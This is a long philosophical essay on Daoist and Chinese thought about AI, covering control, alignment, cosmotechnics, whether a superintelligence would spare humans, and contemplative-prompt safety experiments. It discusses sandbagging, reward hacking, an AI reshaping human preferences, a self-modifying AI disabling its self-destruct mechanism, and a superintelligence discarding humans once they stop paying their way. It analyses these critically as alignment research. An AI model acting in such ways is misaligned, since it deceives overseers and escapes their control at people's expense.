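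The case against control comes mainly from chapter 57 of the *Laozi*, where the more prohibitions there are, the poorer the people become, and the more laws there are, the more robbers. When the sage does not interfere, the people transform themselves. D'Ambrosio concedes that this looks like prediction and control too, since the sage knows which policies fail and brings order to the country by holding back. He answers that the *Laozi* offers a loose guide and does not aim at a result fixed in advance. That seems fair, because someone can know that a hedge does better with less pruning without knowing where each branch will grow.

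### What AI can do in late 2026

D'Ambrosio describes AI as finding correlations in data about human behaviour. He agrees with Cathy O'Neil, a critic of algorithms, that big data records the past and cannot invent the future. This describes a film recommender well, but not a system that proves new theorems, because no record of past behaviour contained those proofs. He also finds little room for ambiguity in AI, yet people routinely give language models vague instructions and often get what they meant.

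He infers that because AI consists of algorithms, it can only see the world as a mathematical problem. But the way a mind works does not determine what it can think about. Human brains run on electrical and chemical signals, and people can still think about things other than electricity and chemistry.

AI's success in mathematics does not completely refute him, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody can check a forecast of a marriage until the couple has lived through it. D'Ambrosio, borrowing an example from the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, says that people may know when the first snow of the year will fall but not how it will make them feel.

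A machine can gain power without complete knowledge. Chess programs beat the best human players though they cannot calculate the whole game. Even if the world is as mysterious as the *Laozi* suggests, an AI that predicted events somewhat better than people could still outmanoeuvre them.

D'Ambrosio's doubts apply better to people's control of AI than to AI's control of the world. He notes that programmers do not know why a model produces one word rather than another, and he thinks full transparency is partly impossible. If so, people who expect to predict and control a superintelligence are making the mistake he describes.

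### Alignment as a system of rewards

The economist Joshua Gans rewarded his daughter with a piece of candy whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet. She soon worked out that she could earn more by making him drink lots of water. Brian Christian, who has written a book about alignment, suggests that Gans scold her just enough to cancel the gain. D'Ambrosio retells the story because this remedy repairs one mechanism with another. The girl would stop making her brother drink so much, but she would learn nothing about being a good sister.

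D'Ambrosio thinks engineers approach alignment in the same spirit. To make an algorithm respect privacy, for example, they define "differential privacy", which compares what someone could learn from a dataset with and without a particular person's record. A system can satisfy this definition without protecting everything people mean by privacy. He concludes that "AI itself is an ethic", because in AI only what engineers can turn into something to optimise matters, much as a utilitarian decides before looking at any situation that only consequences count.

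Alignment researchers would accept much of this, and they tell stories like Gans's too. But developers now also train models on written principles and examples in ordinary language, so they can teach honesty without first having a formula for it. The training still rewards whatever looks honest to the grader, so the daughter's trick remains possible.

D'Ambrosio is more sympathetic to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. D'Ambrosio thinks such a machine could not find loopholes, because it starts without a goal to maximise. But satisfying preferences is a goal, and a machine could pursue it by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

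He suggests, as his own amendment, that the machine might remain uncertain and might enhance people's preferences instead of maximising their satisfaction. An uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. It loses that reason once it is certain that its own judgement is better. Lasting uncertainty could therefore make a machine safer, though nobody has shown how to keep a very capable learner uncertain as its evidence grows.

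D'Ambrosio recommends humility mainly to people. Judges in some places have to consider sentences that an algorithm suggests, and reformers usually want to make the algorithm fairer or more transparent. D'Ambrosio asks why anyone wants it in the courtroom at all. He thinks there would be less unfairness if people adopted AI more slowly and considered where it belongs. Courts can follow this advice because they can do without the software. A company whose competitors have already adopted AI would find that harder, and individual humility will not protect anyone from a superintelligence that somebody else builds.

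### Embodied skill

In *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?*, a chapter in Song's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, Robin Wang (2021) brings Daoist philosophy into the debate about AI because AI is already part of everyday life. Whether a machine can flow depends on what flowing involves, and the stories about craftsmen in the *Zhuangzi* are a good source on this.

In chapter 13, Wheelwright Bian sees a duke reading and tells him that the book contains only the dregs of dead men. The duke threatens to kill him unless he can explain himself. Bian answers that when he makes a wheel, the chisel slides if he works too slowly and jams if he hurries. He can feel the right speed in his hands, but he can't put it into words or teach it to his son, so he is still making wheels at seventy. The South China Morning Post's *How Taoist teachings can expose the hype and pretensions of artificial intelligence* uses this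 story to suggest that computers may be unable, even in principle, to capture human intelligence.

Bian's speech is a strong objection to older AI, which followed rules that programmers wrote down. Machine learning largely avoids the objection. As D'Ambrosio says, computers became good at recognising cats when programmers stopped trying to define a cat and gave the computers labelled pictures instead. Language models learn mostly from written words, which Bian would call dregs, yet they have got much further than he would have expected.

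However, the stories may be about free and effortless action rather than competence. *Butcher Ding*, an article on the *Zhuangzi*'s craftsmen, argues that the practical results are a side effect of such action, and that Zhuangzi isn't interested in developing skills for work. On this reading, Cook Ding loses nothing important when a machine carves an ox better than he does. Embodied skill protects a way of being absorbed in the world, which a person can enjoy without being the best at anything.

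This is a good reason to keep making wheels, but it gives people no security against a more capable machine.

### The bright machine and the dim human

Robin Wang's more recent essay, *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026), moves from skill to knowledge. It begins with the line "The bright Dao appears dim" from chapter 41 of the *Laozi*. In the same chapter, advancing seems like retreating, a smooth path looks uneven, and the highest virtue resembles a valley. Wang takes these paradoxes to mean that the deepest things are not conspicuous.

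In Wang's view, AI works toward maximum brightness by removing uncertainty, sharpening distinctions and treating ambiguity as noise. Humans are also capable of "dim knowing", in which they choose to hesitate, wander or leave something unexplained. For instance, a friend who understands exactly why a marriage failed may decide not to explain it on the evening of the divorce, and someone who loves a poem may not want a final account of what it means. She thinks machines cannot dim themselves in this way.

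In chapter 41, though, dimness is how Dao looks to others, not something people choose. The line about softening the glare, in chapters 4 and 56, would support Wang's idea better because it describes someone or something making its own light less harsh.

Her claim about machines is also doubtful. Language models can already say they are unsure, ask a question before answering, or leave an ambiguous poem ambiguous if the user wants. Wang might reply that a model does this only because people trained it to, and that it does not choose to be dim. But people also learn tact from others, so training alone doesn't show that the model isn't choosing.

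A machine that really could dim itself might be more worrying, because a brilliant system that looks dim can mislead people trying to find out whether it is dangerous. Researchers already test for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, perhaps to avoid restrictions.

Wang's essay is more convincing about what people should preserve in themselves. If they get used to immediate answers, they may lose the patience to keep thinking about a question. Dimness protects that patience, and perhaps some privacy and tenderness between people. But human worth should not depend on dimness, because people would still matter if a machine could also hesitate.

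### Yuk Hui and cosmotechnics

Yuk Hui, a philosopher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, questions the more basic assumption that technology is the same everywhere. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, Hui (2016) introduces the term "cosmotechnics" for the unification of the cosmic order and the moral order through technical activities. In other words, how people make and use things depends on what they think the world is like and how they think they should live in it.

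One of his main examples is Chinese medicine, which describes the body in the same terms as the cosmos, such as yin and yang. Another is Confucian ritual, in which people could maintain morality only by using the ritual vessels properly. Hui calls a tool or vessel *qi*, which is written with a different character from the *qi* that means primordial energy. He reads the history of Chinese thought about technology as a series of attempts to unite tools with Dao.

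Myths about the origin of technology also differ. In the Greek story, the Titan Prometheus steals fire for humanity and Zeus punishes him. In the Chinese myths, the goddess Nüwa makes people out of clay and later mends the broken sky with coloured stones. Shennong, the "divine farmer", invents agriculture and medicine, and risks poisoning himself by tasting hundreds of plants to find out which are edible. In these myths, people owe their technology to the kindness of ancient sages rather than to theft from the gods.

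Hui connects this difference to a broader one in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, where he tells Gardels that the Greeks and the Chinese both noticed opposites such as heaven and humanity, but the Greeks saw contradictions where the Chinese saw continuity. In his view, Chinese thought is basically about relations, and Western thought about what things are in themselves. He admits that this risks oversimplifying, and the *Zhuangzi*'s contrast between the ox's feet and the ring in its nose is one of several cases that don't fit it well.

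In a later interview with Perera and Koh (2024), in *Placing Technology*, Hui rejects the popular idea that the East is organic and the West mechanistic. He says that Chinese intellectuals and Western scholars of China adopted this opposition only in the early twentieth century, and that cybernetics, the theory of feedback that Ning also uses, has already overcome the division between organism and machine. These claims are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rid AI of Western dualism by adding Chinese oneness. People can build a highly integrated system that runs on feedback and still use it to monitor and control everyone.

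It also puts him at odds with D'Ambrosio. Hui (2023) writes in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* that ChatGPT does more than match patterns, because modern machines use their own results to adjust what they do next. He later told Perera and Koh that dismissing such a system as mechanical is a mistake.

### Why tradition is not an accessory

Hui doubts that people can simply add tradition to modern technology, mainly because of Chinese history. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–1842), and Britain and France defeated it again in 1860. As New Philosopher's *Cultural connections* explains, Chinese reformers then tried to import Western weapons and machinery without changing Chinese thought. Their slogan was "Chinese substance and western function".

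Hui calls this plan "Cartesian", after the philosopher Descartes, who separated mind from body. The reformers believed Chinese thought could remain the mind while Western technology served as its tool. But railways, factories and engineering schools changed how people worked and what they valued, so technology ended up shaping the culture. Hui told Lovink (2017), in *For a Philosophy of Technology in China*, that Chinese thought was "carried away".

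Hui doesn't want a return to tradition either. He points to Japan's Kyoto School, a group of philosophers who wanted to "overcome modernity" during the Second World War by drawing on an Eastern idea of nothingness. Hui says their project ended in fascism and imperialism. He also dislikes Chinese "creative towns" that turn heritage into a product. He thinks going back is a trap and merely adapting leads to oblivion, so people have to reinvent the relation between Dao and tools.

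This applies to some proposals for symbiosis. When Zeng puts the true person on a slide about superintelligence, or Ning attaches a line of the *Laozi* to an audit log, the technology stays much the same. Hui would probably see these as another attempt to combine Chinese substance with Western function.

However, techniques sometimes survive without their cosmology. In the 1970s, Chinese scientists extracted the malaria drug artemisinin from sweet wormwood, with help from a recipe by Ge Hong, a fourth-century Daoist alchemist. The drug cures patients who have never heard of yin and yang. Hui could reply that something else was lost when the remedy became a pill, such as a way of understanding illness. That may be true, but the loss doesn't obviously make the pill worse.

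Hui is also vague about what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like today. When Gardels remarked that its main examples so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state, Hui answered that a better social credit algorithm would only add to the existing global technology. He wants a new framework for progress and opposes a single worldwide "singularity", the point at which AI would become too advanced for humans to understand. But several superintelligences with different cosmologies would not necessarily be safer than one, especially if they competed.

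### Let it be, or leave it unbuilt

If the desire for control is the mistake, non-coercive action seems to support two opposite policies. People could stop trying to control a powerful AI and let it follow its own course, or they could decide not to build it. They could cite chapter 57 of the *Laozi* for either policy. The sage who does not interfere sounds like a model for leaving an AI alone. But the chapter also warns that sharp instruments bring darkness to the state and that clever techniques make strange things arise, which could be a reason not to build one.

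This chapter is difficult to use in defence of a free AI, because in it the people transform themselves and the instruments cause trouble. Chapter 37 is more useful, because there the ten thousand things transform themselves, and Song counts AI among them. *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, similarly asks whether the ever-changing Dao might be consistent with the evolution of machines. But in the next line of chapter 37, the ruler restrains things with nameless simplicity if desires stir in them after they have transformed. So even this more permissive chapter calls for restraint in some cases, and people might be unable to restrain a superintelligence.

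The case for not building a superintelligence is stronger. The first half of chapter 64 of the Daodejing advises people to deal with things before they exist, since a tree too big to put one's arms around grows from a tiny shoot. In chapter 29, the world is a sacred vessel, and whoever grasps it loses it. Building a superintelligence to run the economy and end disease would be grasping on an enormous scale.

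D'Ambrosio's account of AI supports the same conclusion. If AI is the most powerful tool yet for predicting and controlling people, setting it free would not make the world less controlled, because the AI would go on predicting and steering people, who would have no say in it.

Choosing not to build superintelligence is different from stopping others from building it. A ban would need inspectors and penalties, and chapter 57 condemns prohibitions. Chapter 3 is more helpful because its sage keeps clever people from daring to act. It also suggests removing temptation, since people do not steal if nobody prizes rare goods. Governments could try to take the profit and glory out of the race to build superintelligence, though they would probably need inspectors too.

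Neither D'Ambrosio nor Wang chooses between the two policies. D'Ambrosio denies that the gardener who refused the well-sweep was rejecting technology as such, and his advice is mostly about where and how fast people should use AI. His suggestion about lasting uncertainty assumes that engineers will keep building AI. Wang writes about what people should keep in themselves.

In 2023, Hui argued that people should suspend their habit of imagining machines as rival humans, rather than the development of AI. He wanted them to treat machines as prostheses that extend human abilities, and called the singularity a myth so far. He also pointed out that people once feared trains and aeroplanes, and that few now expect these to slip out of control. But the comparison offers little comfort, because AI agents, unlike trains, make plans and now carry out long tasks largely on their own.

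Hui has since sounded more worried. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, he said in a July 2026 interview about his book *Kant Machine* that the race for AI shows the kind of hubris that can end in war. He also called alignment the wrong question, arguing that norms differ between cultures and even within a country, and that a machine cannot be morally autonomous because it always follows rules someone else imposed.

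Neither reason justifies giving up on alignment. People disagree about many norms, but hardly anyone wants a machine to kill everybody, so developers could at least start there. And something can escape control without having moral autonomy, as forest fires do.

Hui's practical conclusion is better. He says that people cannot outsource judgement, whether to weapons that select their own targets or to chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. This principle would limit what people hand over to AI, and they could apply it without first settling whether AI has a naturalness of its own. The limit would still need the kind of external oversight Zeng wants, because a sufficiently capable system might make a decision that people had refused to delegate to it.

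## Whether cosmic unity gives a stronger agent reason to spare humans

A superintelligence that could override human decisions could also decide how much room to leave for humans. Even if all things are one, it does not follow that the superintelligence would leave them plenty, because the argument still lacks a reason for a much stronger agent not to push people aside when they get in its way.

The claim that all things are one could give a stronger AI reason to spare humans as a fact about the world, as an ideal for human conduct, or as a value the AI holds. An argument can easily shift from one of these to another. Song, for example, starts from the common origin of all beings and ends by advising people to be modest.

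### Fact, ideal and value

Even if humans and machines share one source or substance, that alone would not give a superintelligence reason to spare humans. Humans would share it with the smallpox virus too, and they eradicated that virus. The cosmos would also be just as unified if a superintelligence removed every human.

Unity is a more substantive claim if it means that things depend on one another. Today's AI depends on people who make chips and keep power stations running, so even an AI that cared nothing for people would have a reason to keep them alive, though it might still treat them badly, as parasites harm the hosts they depend on. But this dependence comes from present technology, which a superintelligence would be very good at changing.

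As an ideal for human conduct, unity calls for modesty and restraint. It could do the most good before a superintelligence exists, because people who took it seriously might decide not to build one. Once one exists, the ideal's effects would be indirect. People who used fewer resources and made fewer threats would be easier for it to live with, and if Zeng is right that AI will copy how humans treat nature, kindness to other species might help. But the ideal is meant for humans, so the superintelligence would be free to ignore it.

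If the AI itself values unity, the more powerful party could have a reason to spare humans. Engineers would have to instil that value and make it last. The value would also have to protect humans, which not every kind of unity does.

### When coexistence stops paying

Suppose a superintelligence has an aim of its own, such as building telescopes across the galaxy. Humans add 5 units of progress toward that aim by repairing machines and running power stations, but they use land and electricity that would otherwise add 2. The superintelligence is 3 units better off with them, so it keeps them even if it doesn't care about them.

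Then the AI builds robots that do most of the work. Humans now add only 1 unit and still use 2, so the AI no longer gains from coexistence.

| Situation | Humans add | Humans cost | Value the AI places on humans | Total for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI needs human workers | 5 | 2 | 0 | +3 |
| Robots do most of the work | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Robots do most of the work, and people live frugally | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
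| Robots do most of the work, and the AI values humans | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

This table has no column for the fact that all things are one because it is the same in every row. The ideal for human conduct can reduce the resources people use, and if very frugal people used less than 1 unit, the AI would gain from coexistence again. But people need some land and food, so frugality stops being enough if their contribution keeps falling towards zero. After that, only a value that the AI places on humans can make up the difference. With the numbers in the second row, that value has to be more than 1 unit.

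Two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's work covers its upkeep. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, yet most farmers stopped keeping them because they ate too much for the work they did.

The AI would also lose resources in a conflict. If removing humans would use up 3 units, it would do better to accept a loss of 1 by sparing them, though this protects people only while they can still fight back. More hopefully, a superintelligence with enormous resources might have little use for the last few units. It would then lose very little by leaving the Earth to people, and even a faint concern for them might be enough reason to do so.

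Language models give some idea of how cooperation depends on incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Playing repeatedly gives them a reason to cooperate, since a betrayed player can retaliate. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes a tournament in which the game had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. Google's Gemini cooperated only 2.2 percent of the time. OpenAI's model kept cooperating almost every time, and its rivals eliminated it. These were older models, but any agent that cooperates for the payoff should behave roughly as Gemini did.

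*Cooperation Without Kindness or Strategy*, a forum post, distinguishes three kinds of cooperation, based on incentives, feeling or identification. A player that identifies with another counts the other's gains as its own. The dilemma then disappears, because it requires two players with separate interests. This is probably the most useful meaning of "all things are one" for a machine.

But an AI that identified with everything could still give up parts of it, including humans. Suppose living is worth 10 units to humans and the AI counts those units as its own. In the second row of the table, its total rises from −1 to +9. However, the AI would count everyone else's gains too. If the 2 units needed to support humans could instead support digital minds whose lives were worth 20, it would prefer to replace humans with them.

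To be safe, humans need an AI that values humans in particular, or one that refuses to sacrifice any being for a greater overall good. Impartial concern for the whole is not enough. In chapter 5 of the *Laozi*, heaven and earth are impartial, and they treat all things as straw dogs, ritual objects that were discarded after use.

### Arguments from interest and recognition

Some Chinese philosophers argue for coexistence on other grounds. Wang and Ma of Xiamen University describe two possible futures. In a "homo-intelligence society", each new kind of advanced intelligence destroys and replaces the one before it, in a zero-sum contest that humans would lose to a superintelligence. In a "hetero-intelligence society", several kinds live together and benefit from one another. Humanity's task is to bring about the second before the contest starts.

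Wang and Ma take the terms "zero-sum" and "positive-sum" from game theory but do not work out what either side would gain. This matters because a positive-sum game can still leave the stronger player worse off. For example, if robots do most of the work, the AI might lose 1 unit by coexisting with humans while they gain 10. The sum is positive, but an AI that counts only its own units would still prefer to be rid of them.

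Wang and Ma's practical advice deals with this problem better than their theory does. They want engineers to cultivate compassion in AI as early as possible, which would supply the missing value and, they think, probably prevent extinction or enslavement. They also want people to give up the principle that AI may only obey humans, and to move from blocking its dangers towards channelling them. Giving up obedience makes sense only if the compassion is reliable, and they don't explain how anyone would check that.

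Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, is clearer about the limits of self-interest. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Xia argues that current methods cannot give AI a full grasp of human values, because so much common sense comes from having a body with needs. A machine with a vulnerable body might acquire common sense, but it would also form its own values, which might be hostile. Xia therefore wants to replace alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

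To explain how humans and machines could benefit each other, Xia borrows the ecological principle that two species that live the same way in the same place compete until one disappears. To avoid this, designers could make machines prefer sandy deserts and leave the sunny plains to people. Each side would also keep skills the other needs. For example, machines might process data while people produce the electricity.

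To keep this up, people must not let a superintelligence control the production of every resource or become more general than they are. In effect, Xia wants to hold the human contribution at 5 by preventing the AI from learning to do without people. That might work, but a machine that met this condition would hardly be a superintelligence. (Deserts are also excellent places for solar panels, so the machines might not need anyone's electricity for long.)

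Xia concedes that symbiosis based on interests is difficult to sustain with superintelligence. People also often fight over things other than resources, such as religion, and the philosopher Axel Honneth explains many conflicts as struggles for recognition. Xia concludes that humans and machines must each acknowledge that the other has worth beyond its usefulness. This requires a shared world of experience, so a safe machine should be capable of empathy as well as vulnerable.

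Recognition comes closer than cosmic unity to what the example requires, because it is directed at the other party rather than at the whole. It is less clear why the machine would recognize humans. People mostly want recognition from those whose opinion they respect, and a superintelligence might not care what humans thought of it. Xia's answer is to give the machine a body that can suffer. The machine would then have something in common with people, but it would also have a reason to protect itself from them.

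Zhao Tingyang, a Beijing philosopher, is much gloomier in his 2022 book on AI. He defines superintelligence as AI that goes beyond general intelligence and is self-conscious. In a review of the book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou writes that Zhao expects an "ontological revolution in human existence". Humans would no longer be the only beings able to make rules for the world, and might cease to exist. A self-conscious machine could rewrite its own programs and invent a universal language in which to reinterpret every system it had inherited.

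Zhao therefore wants engineers to build self-destruct mechanisms into superintelligence, and a world authority to limit dangerous projects. He bases the authority on *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea that he has reworked into a theory of world order. So an author who takes Chinese philosophy seriously can use it to argue for control rather than partnership. But the self-destruct mechanism has an obvious weakness, because a machine that can rewrite its own programs can presumably find the part that destroys it.

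### What belief in unity did for China's forests

Even if an AI valued unity, it might not act on that value when something else was at stake. Imperial China offers a rough precedent. People there had power over forests and animals, and much of the educated class believed that heaven and humanity belonged together. The precedent is rough partly because scholars dispute whether that belief was ever about nature.

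The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan addressed the question in a 1968 article on discrepancies between environmental attitudes and behaviour in Europe and China. Adams, in *Yi-Fu Tuan*, says that in this early work Tuan was suspicious of the ideal of harmony between humans and their environment. Tuan discussed China again in a 1975 lecture. Tuan (1976), in *Chinese Attitudes to Nature*, estimates that forests and woodlands could once have covered almost half of China's present territory. By the early twentieth century they covered less than 9 percent. Tuan concluded that Chinese philosophy and religion, though benign towards nature, "could do little to preserve nature from man".

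People cleared trees for farmland, timber and fuel. In the Song dynasty, which produced some of China's finest landscape paintings, the metal industries burned huge amounts of charcoal. The historian Robert Hartwell calculated that minting coins in 1080 would have taken a forest of 22,000 medium-sized trees if charcoal had been the only fuel. Buddhists protected the trees around their temples, but they also introduced cremation, which used a great deal of wood. Tang dynasty officials wrote with ink made from the soot of burnt pine, and as the bureaucracy grew, the Taihang mountains lost their trees.

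Tuan blames organised power and a growing population for this, not pride or a belief that humans should dominate nature. His explanation weakens the hope that a superintelligence with the right view of the cosmos would be harmless. A superintelligence would have far more organised power than the Tang bureaucracy, and it could ruin people's surroundings without any ill will.

Tuan recounts that when the Sui and Tang dynasties built their capital, Chang'an, astronomers measured the noon shadow and observed the North Star to align the walls with the heavens. Builders levelled villages and uprooted trees to make room for the straight avenues. They left one old locust tree standing out of line because the chief architect used to sit under it and the emperor wanted to honour him. Someone's attachment to this particular tree saved it, but accord with heaven did not protect the villages or the other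 trees.

Defenders of the tradition can reply that things might have been worse without it. Ancient texts describe inspectors of mountains and forests who limited when people could cut wood, and Mencius advised a king to do the same. Nobody can test how much these ideas helped. Tuan answers that the warnings were responses to repeated environmental crises. The official Pan Yue, quoted in *Confucianism, Ecology and Religion*, makes the bolder claim that such philosophy helped Chinese culture survive for thousands of years, which may be true, although China lost most of its forests in that time.

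A better reply is that unity with heaven never required people to leave nature alone. Weller (2011), in *Chinese Cosmology and the Environment*, explains that most people thought the cosmic system should work for human benefit, as long as nobody went against its course. A *fengshui* expert, for instance, adjusts a house or a grave so that the flow of *qi* favours the family. The same outlook makes rare animals attractive as food, because strange creatures from remote places seem to have especially powerful *qi*. On this account, people who ate endangered species were following their ideal.

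Weller also credits the tradition with the rice paddy, an entirely artificial landscape that has stayed productive and stable for centuries. And religion could still move people to resist pollution. In 1990, residents of Kaohsiung in Taiwan were about to vote on a new oil-processing plant when the goddess Guanyin, speaking through a woman in a crowded temple, announced that the plant would doom the neighbourhood. The opponents won the vote. But the goddess warned of danger to the residents themselves, and a superintelligence would not have to live next to whatever it built.

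If a superintelligence adopted this version of unity and put itself in the human role, it might treat people as farmers treated the land. Some people would do well, as rice does, because the superintelligence managed them carefully for its own benefit. Others would be harmed, as pangolins are when people hunt them for their scales and meat.

The precedent applies less well to a single superintelligence. Millions of households, many of them poor, caused the deforestation, and no single person decided on it. One superintelligence with plenty of resources could apply a principle far more consistently, though several competing ones might behave more like the households.

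### Experiments with non-dual principles

Researchers have begun to test whether contemplative ideas change how AI models behave. In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2025) propose building four principles into AI. They draw mainly on Buddhism and mention Daoism only as a subject for future work. But one of the principles is non-duality, the view that self and other are not fundamentally separate, which is close to the oneness of the *Zhuangzi*.

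They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful prompts, and compared its ordinary answers with those it gave after six kinds of added instruction. GPT-4o then graded the answers.

| Added instruction | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness: hold beliefs and goals lightly | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation: first reflect on biases and possible harms | 68.9 |
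| Mindfulness: watch for harmful impulses and correct them | 69.4 |
| Non-duality: self and other are not separate | 71.3 |
| Boundless care: put the relief of suffering first | 71.6 |
| All four principles together | 74.7 |

All four principles together raised the score by 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect. Emptiness alone made no statistically significant difference.

These results are weaker evidence for non-duality than they look. Prior relaxation doesn't mention oneness, yet it came within 2.4 points of non-duality by having the model think about harms and ethics before it answered. The non-duality instruction also included plain moral advice, such as avoiding adversarial behaviour and considering everyone's well-being, which may account for most of its effect.

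The grading is also a problem, because wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 percent of the score. When a student asked for help with cheating, the ordinary answer refused in one line. The answer with boundless care also refused, but it sympathised and suggested ways to study. This scoring rewards the second answer for being kinder, although it is no safer.

Laukkonen and colleagues also report that the principles increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by more than seven standard deviations. The effect is probably that large because the model's behavior varied very little between runs. The cooperation itself is unsurprising, since the model had been told that harming others harms the whole. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma also gain from mutual cooperation, whereas the AI in the table gains nothing by keeping humans once robots do most of the work.

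*Worldviews in Large Language Models*, a later study by Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), addresses some of these problems. They tested a 171-word prompt containing the same four principles on up to eight models from six laboratories. The first test was a psychological survey of whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Without a prompt, the models as a group scored below the average of 5,171 people on all four. The contemplative prompt moved them closer to the human average on "safe" and "alive", with medium effect sizes of 0.58 and 0.63.

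They then tested the models on 300 dangerous requests about subjects such as chemistry and biology. A grader labelled each answer only as safe or unsafe, so answers got no credit for a kind tone. Three of the models were already nearly always safe. The other five gave safe answers between 36 and 72 percent of the time, and the contemplative prompt raised that share sharply. It caused few extra refusals of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), which makes it an improvement on just making a model overcautious.

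But other prompts also helped, including one that told models they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes, though it worked largely by making them refuse more requests of every kind. Long conversations between two copies of the same model also led to safer answers afterwards, especially when the copies drifted into what researchers call "spiritual bliss", an exchange of gratitude and meditative language. But the conversations that reached this state came mostly from different models than those that did not. In one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests succeed less often. Lopez-Sola and colleagues accept that the spiritual content may play only a small part and that their evidence linking worldviews to safety is correlational.

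Some of the changes in belief are not very reassuring either. The contemplative prompt moved models towards determinism and the view that truth is relative. Across the prompts, the shift most closely associated with safer answers was towards a relative moral standard, but people whose survival depended on a machine's values would probably want it to hold at least one of them absolutely.

A prompt also works only while someone supplies it, so it shows little about what an AI would value if left to itself. Training can shape a model more deeply. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive. In direct comparisons on principles not used in training, five models trained this way beat ordinary system prompting between 82.5 and 94.7 percent of the time. The method could presumably also make a model follow a principle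 of oneness more faithfully. But it teaches models to follow principles that someone else provides, and a superintelligence might be able to choose its own.

Machines might also extend oneness to each other before they extended it to people. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) presents evidence that models can cooperate more when they learn how similar another player's decisions are to their own, even though each is trying to maximise its own points. A superintelligence would share Dao with humans, but its way of thinking would probably be much closer to that of other AI systems.

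A closer test of the value humans need an AI to hold would give a model control of some resources and pair it with a party that used more than it contributed. The model could also delete the principle of oneness from its own instructions. Researchers could then see whether it kept the principle and whether it kept supporting the other party.
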